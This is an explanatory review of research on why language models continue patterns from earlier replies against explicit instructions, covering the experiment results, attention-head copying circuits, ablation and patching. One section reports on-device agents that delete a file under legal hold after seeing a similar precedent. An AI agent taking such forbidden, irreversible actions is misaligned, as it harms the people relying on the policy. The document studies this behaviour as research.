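# Do in-context copying mechanisms make language models continue patterns against instructions?

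## How a language model reads a conversation, and what the question asks

An instruction-pattern conflict is a prompt in which an explicit instruction calls for one behaviour while earlier examples show another. Camassa and Shiller (2026) give a simple example in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. The user first asks the model to answer "USA" to every question in the conversation. The transcript then shows the assistant answering "EU" to a series of questions, including who wrote *Anna Karenina* and what the chemical symbol for oxygen is. The experimenters wrote these replies, not the model. When the user then asks a new question, many models answer "EU".

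One possible explanation is that some attention heads, the components that move information from earlier text to the current point, copy that earlier text. Camassa and Shiller suggest this, but they measured only what the models wrote, not what happened inside them. Testing the idea requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a conversation to its next word, and of how researchers intervene in that process.

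### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The model's probabilities are computed from logits, which are scores that can be any number. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary: P(EU) = exp(z_EU) / Σ exp(z_t), where z_t is the logit of token t. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose "USA" and "EU" are the only serious candidates and "EU" leads by one logit. Then "EU" has a probability of about 73% and "USA" 27%, and a component that adds two logits to "USA" swaps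 the two figures. If "EU" led by six, the same component would raise "USA" from about 0.2% to 1.8%. The component adds two logits in both cases, but its effect looks decisive in the first and negligible in the second when measured in probabilities. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the difference between two logits more than the other measures they compare.

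A language model passes tokens through a stack of layers to produce logits. It holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits for the next token. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole conversation.

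Each layer has a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head's output at position i as Σ a_ij x_j W_OV, summed over all positions j up to and including i. Here x_j is the vector at position j, and the weight a_ij sets how much that vector contributes. The weights come from a softmax over how well each vector matches the current one under a learned matrix, so they add up to one. Another learned matrix, W_OV, determines what information the head outputs from the vectors it attends to.

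Because every component adds to the same vector, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original token. In the USA example, one head at the final position might use the earlier "EU" tokens to raise the logit of "EU", while another uses the instruction to raise "USA", and the answer depends on the total for each token. A head's term measures only its direct effect on the logits. The head may also change them indirectly, because later layers use its output.

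### A chat as a single text

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a template joins the messages and adds markers to show whether each belongs to the system (general directions, usually at the top), the user or the assistant. The markers differ between models, even between two chat models that started from the same base model, and a model does far worse with the wrong ones. Usually the sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant reply, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

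Earlier assistant replies are part of the text in this sequence. A typed-in "EU" gets the same markers as a reply the model generated, so the format doesn't distinguish them. The instruction is also text in the sequence. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, it is in the first user message, after a stock system message ("You are a helpful assistant"), and each added reply moves it further from the point where the model has to answer.

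Text in the prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. This is called in-context learning, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two senses of the term. In the narrower sense, the prompt holds several examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, and the model performs the task on a new case. In the broader sense, a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. The paper measures this by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with that at the 50th. The "EU" replies are examples in the narrower sense, although the user never requested the task they demonstrate. Results on the broader measure may not apply to them.

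### What training adds

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining a family of openly documented models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so continuing a pattern is often the right prediction.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a sequence that several open models follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to a collection of prompts. In preference training, which comes next, developers supply pairs of responses, one better than the other, and train the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization trains on these pairs without a separate model to score responses. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues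 made some of the pairs by taking the better response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a reply follows a stated constraint, and training reinforces the replies that pass.

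### How researchers test what a component does

A researcher can record a head's activations, the numbers it computes on a given input, to see which tokens the head attends to and what it outputs. Suppose a head attends to the earlier "EU" tokens while the model answers "EU". This doesn't establish that the head causes the answer, because it might do the same when the model answers "USA". Later layers might not use its output, or other heads might cancel it. An earlier part of the model might also both determine the answer and activate the head. Researchers have to intervene on the model to tell these cases apart.

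Ablation, the simplest method, replaces a component's output with either zeros (zero ablation) or the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Both are imprecise because a head may carry information about the prompt's language or topic as well as about the earlier answers, and ablation removes all of it.

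Activation patching is more selective because it tests only for information that differs between two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with a single activation replaced by the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. For the USA example, a suitable pair would be two transcripts with the same instruction, one with "USA" in the earlier replies and one with "EU".

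Inserting an activation tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda make this distinction and warn that neither property implies the other. Suppose either of two heads can push the answer to "EU" on its own. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time would miss both, but inserting either one into the other transcript produces "EU". If the two heads work only together, removing either breaks the behaviour and inserting either alone does nothing.

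Real models contain spare heads that do little until a researcher ablates another head, then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacement made up about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation can therefore understate how much a head normally contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe heads that consistently work against the correct answer, so disrupting them improves performance. Similarly, a head could be active throughout an instruction violation because it is working against the violation.

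In models of up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and patching technique could change the conclusions of an activation patching experiment, and gave tentative evidence that some techniques push a model outside its normal range of behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors repeat patching results with other metrics, prompts and random seeds, and look for redundant or opposing components.

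Steering adds a vector to the model's activations during a run, whereas patching replaces activations. The researcher chooses a vector that represents something, such as the task "translate into French", and observes whether adding it produces the corresponding behaviour. If it does, the vector can cause that behaviour, but the model may not rely on anything like it when nobody is steering.

### Three claims and two rival explanations

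The idea that copying heads make models break instructions contains three claims:

- Models continue patterns against instructions.
- Copying heads are active when they do.
- Copying heads are the cause.

Counting how often a model continues a pattern against an instruction is enough to establish the behaviour. Showing that the heads are active requires recordings from inside the model, and showing that they cause the behaviour requires intervening on them, using prompts where an instruction and a pattern conflict.

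Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large models. Their main measure was prediction error, so even the causal results do not show what happens when copying conflicts with an instruction.

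Two rival explanations attribute the behavior to something other than copying. In one, the model infers a different task from the examples. If the user never objected to a run of "EU" replies, that is some evidence that the user wants them, and the instruction may have been a mistake. Hermes-4 70B wrote out this reasoning in Camassa and Shiller's experiments. It was instructed to translate into Russian, but the transcript contained 43 turns of French translations. It concluded that the user "might have intended French, and the initial instruction was a mistake", and answered in French. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

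Other experiments lend it some support. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two sets of ten labelled examples, one that several rules could explain and one that only a single rule could explain. Given two, four or eight examples from a set, models applied the intended rule more accurately with the second set, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. So the information in the examples matters as well as their number. The experiment did not test whether an inferred rule overrides an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its prompts told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct how to interpret a word and then used the word in a sentence, across 870 word pairs. A single sentence that used the word contrary to the instruction could override it. One sentence is hardly a repeated pattern, which counts against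 repetition alone as the explanation, although an attention head could still have copied from that sentence.

The other rival explanation is that training gave the instruction too little weight. In post-training, a model may get plenty of practice obeying instructions but very little obeying one that its own earlier replies contradict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show how much an instruction's weight can vary. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and counted how many replies followed each one. In every Qwen model they tested, a policy at the top of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. The policy usually won in the two gpt-oss models, whose developers had trained them to rank system and developer messages above user messages. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72% to 95% of the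 time, but only 23% to 63% when each had its own message. The study didn't test instructions against a run of examples, and the model families differ in more than this one aspect of training. Still, in some models an early instruction in a long chat is at a disadvantage even without any copying.

The explanations can also be true together. A model might infer the task "answer EU" and use copying heads to carry it out. Or the heads might determine the answer only because the instruction has a weak effect. Suppose the heads add three logits to "EU", the instruction adds two to "USA", and nothing else affects the choice. Ablating the heads would make the model answer "USA", but so would training that doubled the instruction's contribution and left the heads unchanged. A successful ablation would therefore show that the heads contribute to the violation, but not whether the copying was too strong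 or the instruction too weak.

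## How often models follow the pattern instead of the instruction

Camassa and Shiller counted how often 13 models followed the instruction rather than the pattern in conversations like the "USA" and "EU" example. Each conversation contains N inserted assistant replies that go against the instruction, followed by a final question that the model answers itself.

N was 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 or 50. At each of these 12 values, every model got the same 35 sets of questions, which makes 420 replies per model for each instruction. A reply scored 1 if it matched the instruction and 0 if it matched the pattern. The instruction-following rate is the average score.

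In five of the conditions, the instruction asked for one fixed phrase in answer to everything, while the inserted replies repeated a different phrase. One condition paired "USA" with "EU". The other four paired "The earth is round" with "The earth is flat" and "I love being helpful" with "I hate being helpful", with each phrase used once as the instructed one. A reply counted only if it matched the right phrase exactly, apart from spaces and punctuation.

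The other eight conditions were task-based. The model had to translate questions into Russian after a run of French translations, write JavaScript after a run of Python, sound casual after formal replies, or express a liking for being helpful in its answers after replies that expressed a dislike. Camassa and Shiller also tested each switch in reverse. They used software to identify the human or programming language of a reply, and a second language model to judge the persona and preference replies. They left out replies that the second model labelled ambiguous.

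### Rates and crossing points

On average, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time in the fixed-output conditions and 43% of the time in the task-based ones, but individual models differed greatly. In the table, the crossing point is the smallest tested N at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed-output rate | Crossing point | Task-based rate | Crossing point |
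|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
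| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B (no reasoning) | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The averages depend heavily on the values of N tested. Half of the 12 values are 8 or lower, so short conversations count for a lot. A model that always followed the instruction with up to six inserted replies, and never with eight or more, would average 42%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. If N had run evenly from 1 to 50, the same model would have averaged 14% at most. The crossing points are therefore more useful than the averages for understanding what happens in a long chat.

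Every model followed instructions much less often at high N in at least some conditions. Camassa and Shiller call the shift from instruction to pattern universal, which is true only in this sense. Llama 3.3 70B still gave the instructed phrase 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies, and its instruction-following dropped sharply only in the task-based conditions. Both Llama models did better with fixed phrases than with tasks, while the other 11 models did worse. Camassa and Shiller don't settle on an explanation. One possibility they raise is that Meta trained these models to adhere to system prompts, but that fits poorly because the instruction was in a user message.

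Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, nearly all the models followed the instruction at high rates after one inserted reply, and six were still above 50% after three. But the crossing points put four models at or below 50% after one reply, and only four above it after three. The crossing points must be right about the results after one reply. Qwen3 235B averaged 1.2% over the 12 values of N, so its rate at N = 1 could have been at most about 14%, even if it was zero at every other value. GPT-5.2's fixed-output average also varies, from 10% in the main results to 17% where Camassa and Shiller compare it with its reasoning version. The gap between the Llama models and Qwen3 235B is far too big for such errors to matter, but the exact rank of GPT-5.2 shouldn't be relied on much.

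These results come from runs that always used the most probable token. Six of the models were also run with ordinary random sampling, which lowered the average rate by 5 percentage points and barely changed the ranking. Camassa and Shiller consider the effect negligible, but the fixed-output rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 26%.

More capable models did not clearly follow the instruction more often. Camassa and Shiller compared instruction-following rates with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, and IFBench, a test of whether replies meet stated constraints. In the fixed-output conditions, neither score correlated significantly with the instruction-following rate (every p-value was above 0.28). In the task-based conditions, the correlation was 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052) and 0.35 for GPQA (p = 0.24). With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant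 at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. It is therefore only weak evidence that robustness and general ability are separate.

All 13 models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different in current models. The wording of the instruction, the stage of post-training and whether the model wrote out its reasoning also changed the rates.

### Repeated phrases and varied replies

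In the task-based conditions, more than half of the scored replies followed the pattern, and copying exact words can explain only part of this behaviour. A model that answers a new question with its French translation can't have copied that translation from earlier in the conversation. A copying head might make French words more likely in general, or supply the opening word, but another mechanism must produce the rest.

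Still, most models resisted the pattern better in the task-based conditions than in the fixed-output ones. This could be because a task makes the model use the content of the question, or because it makes the replies differ from one another. Camassa and Shiller tried to separate these explanations with two follow-ups on three models.

In the classify-question condition, the instruction was to label each question "science" or "humanities" and write only that word. To follow the instruction, the model had to read each question. Every inserted reply was "economics", which fitted none of the questions. In the random-facts condition, the instruction was to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the inserted replies were varied passages about geography. A second version swapped the two topics.

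| Condition | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography, against animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about animals, against geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Task-based average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Having to read the question made little difference for Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2, and both were following the pattern more than half the time by the third "economics". Varying the passages made a large difference, even though the questions no longer mattered. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of robustness.

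Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this conclusion, because it did best with the fixed phrase and much worse with random facts. Camassa and Shiller set it aside in both follow-ups as near its ceiling, but 51% is far from a ceiling. The averages over the three models rise from 39% with the fixed phrase to 57% and 69% with random facts, but Llama moved in the opposite direction, so only two models support the claim about variety.

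Even for those two, the random-facts replies were both longer and more varied. An experiment could separate length from variety by inserting the same long passage every time, but Camassa and Shiller didn't try this. They suggest that repeated single words are ideally suited to copying heads, while longer, freer replies depend more on an internal representation of the task. That would explain the results for Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2. But 50 identical replies are also about the clearest possible evidence that somebody wants that reply, so a model that infers its task from the examples might behave the same way.

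### What models predict about themselves

In the fixed-output conditions, Camassa and Shiller also ran a version in which the user asked the model, just before the final question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The models predicted their own behavior correctly 83.5% of the time. They followed the pattern in 73% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been right 73% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a perfect score because it predicted the pattern and then followed it in every trial.

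Models tended to underestimate how often they would follow the instruction. They predicted that they would follow it in 14.3% of trials and did so in 26.8%. The gap was large for Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted 14% and followed the instruction 93% of the time. Asking for the prediction also changed how often some models followed the instruction. GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14%.

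### Distance or repetition

Every inserted reply adds an example of the pattern and also pushes the instruction further back. If distance alone weakens an instruction's effect on models, the rate would fall as N grows even if the replies in between were unrelated to the instruction. Camassa and Shiller ran no control that separates these two effects. A suitable control would keep 50 turns between the instruction and the final question and change only how many of them contradict the instruction.

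Two of the paper's results suggest that distance from the instruction doesn't fully explain why models follow the pattern. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction much more often when the earlier replies were passages of one to three sentences than when they were single words, even though the passages put far more text between the instruction and the final question. In the prediction experiment, the request for a prediction named the instructed behaviour right before the final question, yet six of the 13 models still followed the instruction less than 10% of the time. That experiment is only a rough control, because the request also named the pattern, and the model's own prediction (usually of the pattern) came between the request and the final question.

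Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in long conversations where the models wrote all the replies themselves, with no inserted contradictions. Each model got a constraint on form or style in the first turn, and then simulated users asked 50 questions in a row. Accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. So models do follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the instruction either, because each mistake stays in the conversation as an example.

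The decline was slower than the one contrary replies can cause. In a harder version, where users added and replaced constraints along the way, Qwen3 235B stayed above 70% for all 50 turns. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, a single contrary reply made the same model abandon a fixed phrase. The instructions were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Canaverde and colleagues also replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. They had chosen constraints that models rarely satisfy unless told to, so most of the earlier replies would have broken the new one. Accuracy nonetheless returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, so the earlier replies did little to stop models from following an instruction that came after them. Accuracy then often dropped faster than it had after the first constraint, which could mean that the older replies regained influence as the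 new instruction got further back in the conversation.

*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the missing control. It used conversations in which the user's request conflicts with the system message, and changed only the assistant's earlier replies, so the number of turns stayed the same. Models built on Llama 3.1 8B complied with the system message more often when every earlier reply was a bland filler ("I understand. Let me help you with your request."), and most often when GPT-4o had written the replies without seeing the conflicting request. The filler may have helped partly by bringing the system message closer, but this can't be why the full replies helped even more. The content of the earlier replies therefore matters, at least in these small models.

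The closest test on newer models concerns agents that act on a user's files and payments. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 open-weight models, 12 of them released between January and September 2026. In one task, an agent receives ten requests to delete files, and the seventh file is under a legal hold, so the agent shouldn't delete it. The third file is an ordinary file in one version of the task and a file whose legal hold the legal department has lifted in the other. Deleting the third file is right in both versions, and everything else is identical, including the distance between the third and seventh files.

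The third file had a large effect on some models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning avoided a violation in 94.5% of episodes with the ordinary file, but in only 47.1% with the formerly held one. For Qwen3.8-27B the figures were 100% and 98.9%, and for Seed-OSS-36B the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. These are close to worst cases, since Tian and colleagues report each model at the sampling setting that gave the largest effect. One such precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, by contrast, models followed the instruction less and less as replies accumulated.

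Tian and colleagues then edited the history. When they changed the agent's earlier deletion to a skip, the agent became more likely to skip the held file too. The same edit for an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. The agents seem to have repeated what they did in the most similar case, since repeating the most common action in the history wouldn't produce this difference.

These tasks don't directly test a conflict between an instruction and a pattern, because the earlier action was correct and the prompt never stated the rule about legal holds. But in a customer-service test where Tian and colleagues stated the relevant rule explicitly, all four models tested with written reasoning switched on also broke it more often after a similar action that was allowed.

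### A single contrary sentence

The competing evidence can be a single sentence, rather than something the assistant did. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* uses a sentence in which a word is used contrary to an instruction about its meaning, and measures the effect by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complete another sentence. For example, if the instruction is to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the instructed completion of "The cat chased the tiny gray" is "letter". Across all the word pairs, the instruction alone raised the probability of the instructed word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

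Next, the experimenters put a sentence between the instruction and the completion. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" in the instructed way, barely changed the result. After "The mouse eats crumbs", "mouse" became the more likely completion again. The two sentences differ by one word and occupy the same place in the prompt, so distance can't explain why only the second reversed the instruction's effect.

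It is less clear whether the model disobeyed, because the instruction was about how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model wrote. A model could read every "letter" as "mouse", as instructed, and still write "mouse" when it needs a word for the animal. The experimenters acknowledge this mismatch, and also that their data can't distinguish a change of interpretation from a tendency to reuse recent words.

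Simple reuse would explain the reversal, since "mouse" was in the sentence that caused it, but it explains two of their other results less well. In one, the instruction was to interpret "mouse" as "letter", and the model had to complete a sentence about posting a letter, so the instructed completion was "mouse". Inserting "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" less likely, even though the word had just appeared. In the other, there was no instruction, and "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the sentence about the cat by 5 percentage points but barely changed that of "letter". A mechanism that made every recent word more likely would have raised "mouse" in the first case and "letter" in the second, so if such a mechanism was at work, something else outweighed it.

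## How attention heads copy words from earlier in the text

If a model keeps answering "EU" because of copying, some component must find the earlier "EU" tokens and raise the logit of "EU" at the current position. Induction heads do this when the current token appeared just before "EU" earlier in the text. Researchers have also found an effect called contextual entrainment, in which any token already in the prompt becomes more probable, whether or not the current token preceded it earlier.

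### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again. An induction head at the second A raises the logit of B. To do so, it has to attend to B because of the token that came before B, but the vector at B's position starts out with no information about that token. An earlier layer has to supply it, which is why *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the circuit as needing two layers. It works in three steps:

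1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, and adds information about that token to the current vector. This works as a tag: the vector at B now records that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares A with the tags at all earlier positions. The tag at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The head outputs information about B, which raises B's logit.

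Olsson and colleagues point out that this rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised word pairs.

Two matrices describe what a head does. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, write the weight that position i gives to an earlier position j as

a_ij = softmax_j ( x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d_h )

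where x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two positions and d_h is the size of the head's internal vectors. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it adds to the current vector.

In an induction head, the part of x_j that matters for the match is the tag. Let e(t) be the vector for token t, and W_prev the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The tag at position j is then roughly e(t_{j−1}) W_prev, and the match score contains the term

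e(t_i) W_QK ( e(t_{j−1}) W_prev )ᵀ / √d_h

Training has shaped these matrices so that the term is large when the token before position j is the same as the current token. The head then copies B if the vector e(B) W_OV W_U has a large entry for B, where W_U is the matrix that converts vectors into logits.

### The USA and EU conversation

In a chat, the same marker token opens every assistant turn. In the "USA" and "EU" conversation, "EU" follows that marker in every inserted reply, so every "EU" carries the marker's tag. The prompt ends with the same marker, so an induction head at that position can match all the tags and attend to every copy of "EU" at once. The match does not depend on the user's questions, which all differ.

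A head may need to match more than one token. If the assistant's marker and the user's marker end in the same token, a head that matched only that token would attend to the first words of the questions as well as the replies. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows a head to match several recent tokens, so that it would attend only to the replies.

The following calculation is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose one head is responsible for all the copying. Each of the N copies of "EU" has a match score of s, and every other token has a score of 0. The system message and instruction contain L other tokens, and each further turn adds c. The softmax gives the copies a combined share of the head's attention equal to

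m = N·e^s / (N·e^s + L + cN)

If the head would raise "EU" by g logits when all its attention is on "EU", the actual boost is g·m. With s = 5, L = 100, c = 20 and g = 8, this gives:

| Copies of "EU" | Share of attention | Boost to "EU" in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 68% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 74% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 77% | 6.1 |
| 16 | 85% | 6.8 |
| 50 | 87% | 7.0 |
| No limit | 88% | 7.05 |

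If the instruction adds 6 logits to "USA" and copying is the only other influence on the choice, the model answers "USA" after up to three copies of "EU" and "EU" from the fourth. An instruction that adds less than 4.4 logits fails at the first copy. Above 7.05 logits, the instruction never fails, because each new copy of "EU" comes with 20 tokens that don't match, so the share of attention on "EU" can't exceed e^s / (e^s + c), or 88%.

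One copying head could therefore produce anything from immediate failure to complete resistance, depending on the strength of the instruction. Camassa and Shiller found this whole range with fixed phrases. But the boost barely grows after the first few copies, so the instruction's strength would have to be between 6.1 and 7.0 logits for a model to fail between the 5th and 50th copy. Three of Camassa and Shiller's 13 models had crossing points in that range. The instruction may happen to have about the right strength in these models, or it may weaken as the chat gets longer. Each new turn adds tokens that compete in the softmax of any head that attends to the instruction. The calculation assumes the instruction's strength is constant, so it leaves this effect out.

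Induction heads can support the instruction as well as the pattern. In another of Camassa and Shiller's conditions, the instructed phrase was "The earth is round" and the replies said "The earth is flat". The two phrases are identical up to the last word. After "is", an induction head can find "flat" N times in the replies and "round" once in the instruction, so it raises the logits of both. The pattern has an advantage in numbers, but it is small with only one or two contrary replies.

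Continuing a task-based pattern, such as a series of French translations, requires a mechanism other than copying words. Examples include concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning, and function vectors, which represent a task.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" first described a circuit in small models built only from attention layers. A head qualified if its weights connected it to a previous-token head as described above. In a large model, researchers would have to trace this connection through many layers and feed-forward networks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to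 (copying).

Most later work ranks heads by prefix matching alone. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, present a sequence of T = 1,000 tokens twice in a row and calculate an induction score for each head:

I = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ a_{i, i−T+1}, for i from T + 1 to 2T − 1

For a token at position i in the second copy, the same token appears earlier at i − T, so the token that followed it is at i − T + 1. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. The score doesn't measure the effect on logits, so a head could score highly without copying anything.

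Crosbie and Shutova use a similar score, with 50 random tokens repeated four times. They note that confirming a true induction head requires examining its mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report very different scores for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. The two procedures almost certainly measure different things, although their descriptions are nearly identical, so they may not rank the same heads highest.

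The behavioural definition can also include heads that reach the right token through a different mechanism, and it leaves out the previous-token heads that the circuit depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, notes that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models with feed-forward networks. High-scoring heads are therefore only candidates for parts of the circuit, and a list of them is incomplete.

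### What happens when researchers switch the heads off

Olsson and colleagues gathered the first large body of evidence in 2022, with more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in 34 models. In small models, ablating the induction heads made predictions improve much less over the course of a text.

Crosbie and Shutova measured performance on specific tasks instead. In one, the model sees ten labelled strings of letters and has to label an eleventh. The label is "Foo" if the string alternates two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. Other tasks use strings such as "V D D D" (recursion) and "X B V B X" (centre-embedding), or word pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal. The experimenters replaced the outputs of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by their averages, and compared this with ablating random heads from the same layers. These are the accuracies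 for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of heads ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91% | 60% | 86% | 52% | 80% |
| Recursion | 92% | 68% | 87% | 53% | 85% |
| Centre-embedding | 80% | 53% | 75% | 51% | 72% |
| Fruit and animal | 99% | 96% | 99% | 69% | 98% |

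Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, in which they left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on alternating letters by 33 percentage points, compared with 40 for full ablation. Matching and copying therefore seem to account for most of what these heads contribute to that task. On fruit and animal pairs, the narrower intervention lowered accuracy by only 17 points, compared with 30 for full ablation, so the heads contributed something else too. The examples for that task also never included the word pair in the question or a pair that shared a word with it in the same role, so the heads must have been matching categories of words as well as exact tokens.

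Bajaj and colleagues used a task closer to plain copying. The prompt contains lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and the model has to repeat the last list. The main measure is the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model next recalls the letter that followed it in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.98 in the intact model. It fell to 0.28 when the experimenters ablated the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, but only to 0.90 when they ablated 50 random heads. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.00 with the top-scoring heads ablated and 1.00 with random heads ablated.

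The contrast between ablating induction heads and ablating random heads depends on how many are ablated. Llama scored 0.12 after losing 100 induction heads and 0.21 after losing 100 random ones, so almost any ablation of that size broke the model's recall. In the base version of Llama, ablating 25 random heads did slightly more damage than ablating 25 induction heads. The result at 50 heads supports a specific role for induction heads, but a researcher who tested only 100 could have missed it.

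Bajaj and colleagues also tested how strong copying is after a single match. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the 251st word. The intact base versions of Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B gave the word that had originally come next probabilities of about 7% and 0.1%, respectively. One match on a single word can therefore be a weak cue, although a chat marker recurs with every turn. Ablating random heads often made the original next word more likely, which suggests that some of those heads normally suppress copying.

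*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) suggests that high-scoring heads are only part of the copying mechanism in GPT-2 small. Wang used the model's weights alone to calculate how strongly each component's output aligns with what every later component reads. One previous-token head had the strongest such connection to all five of the model's known induction heads, which agrees with the circuit definition. A clustering algorithm then placed those five in a group of 30 of the model's 144 heads.

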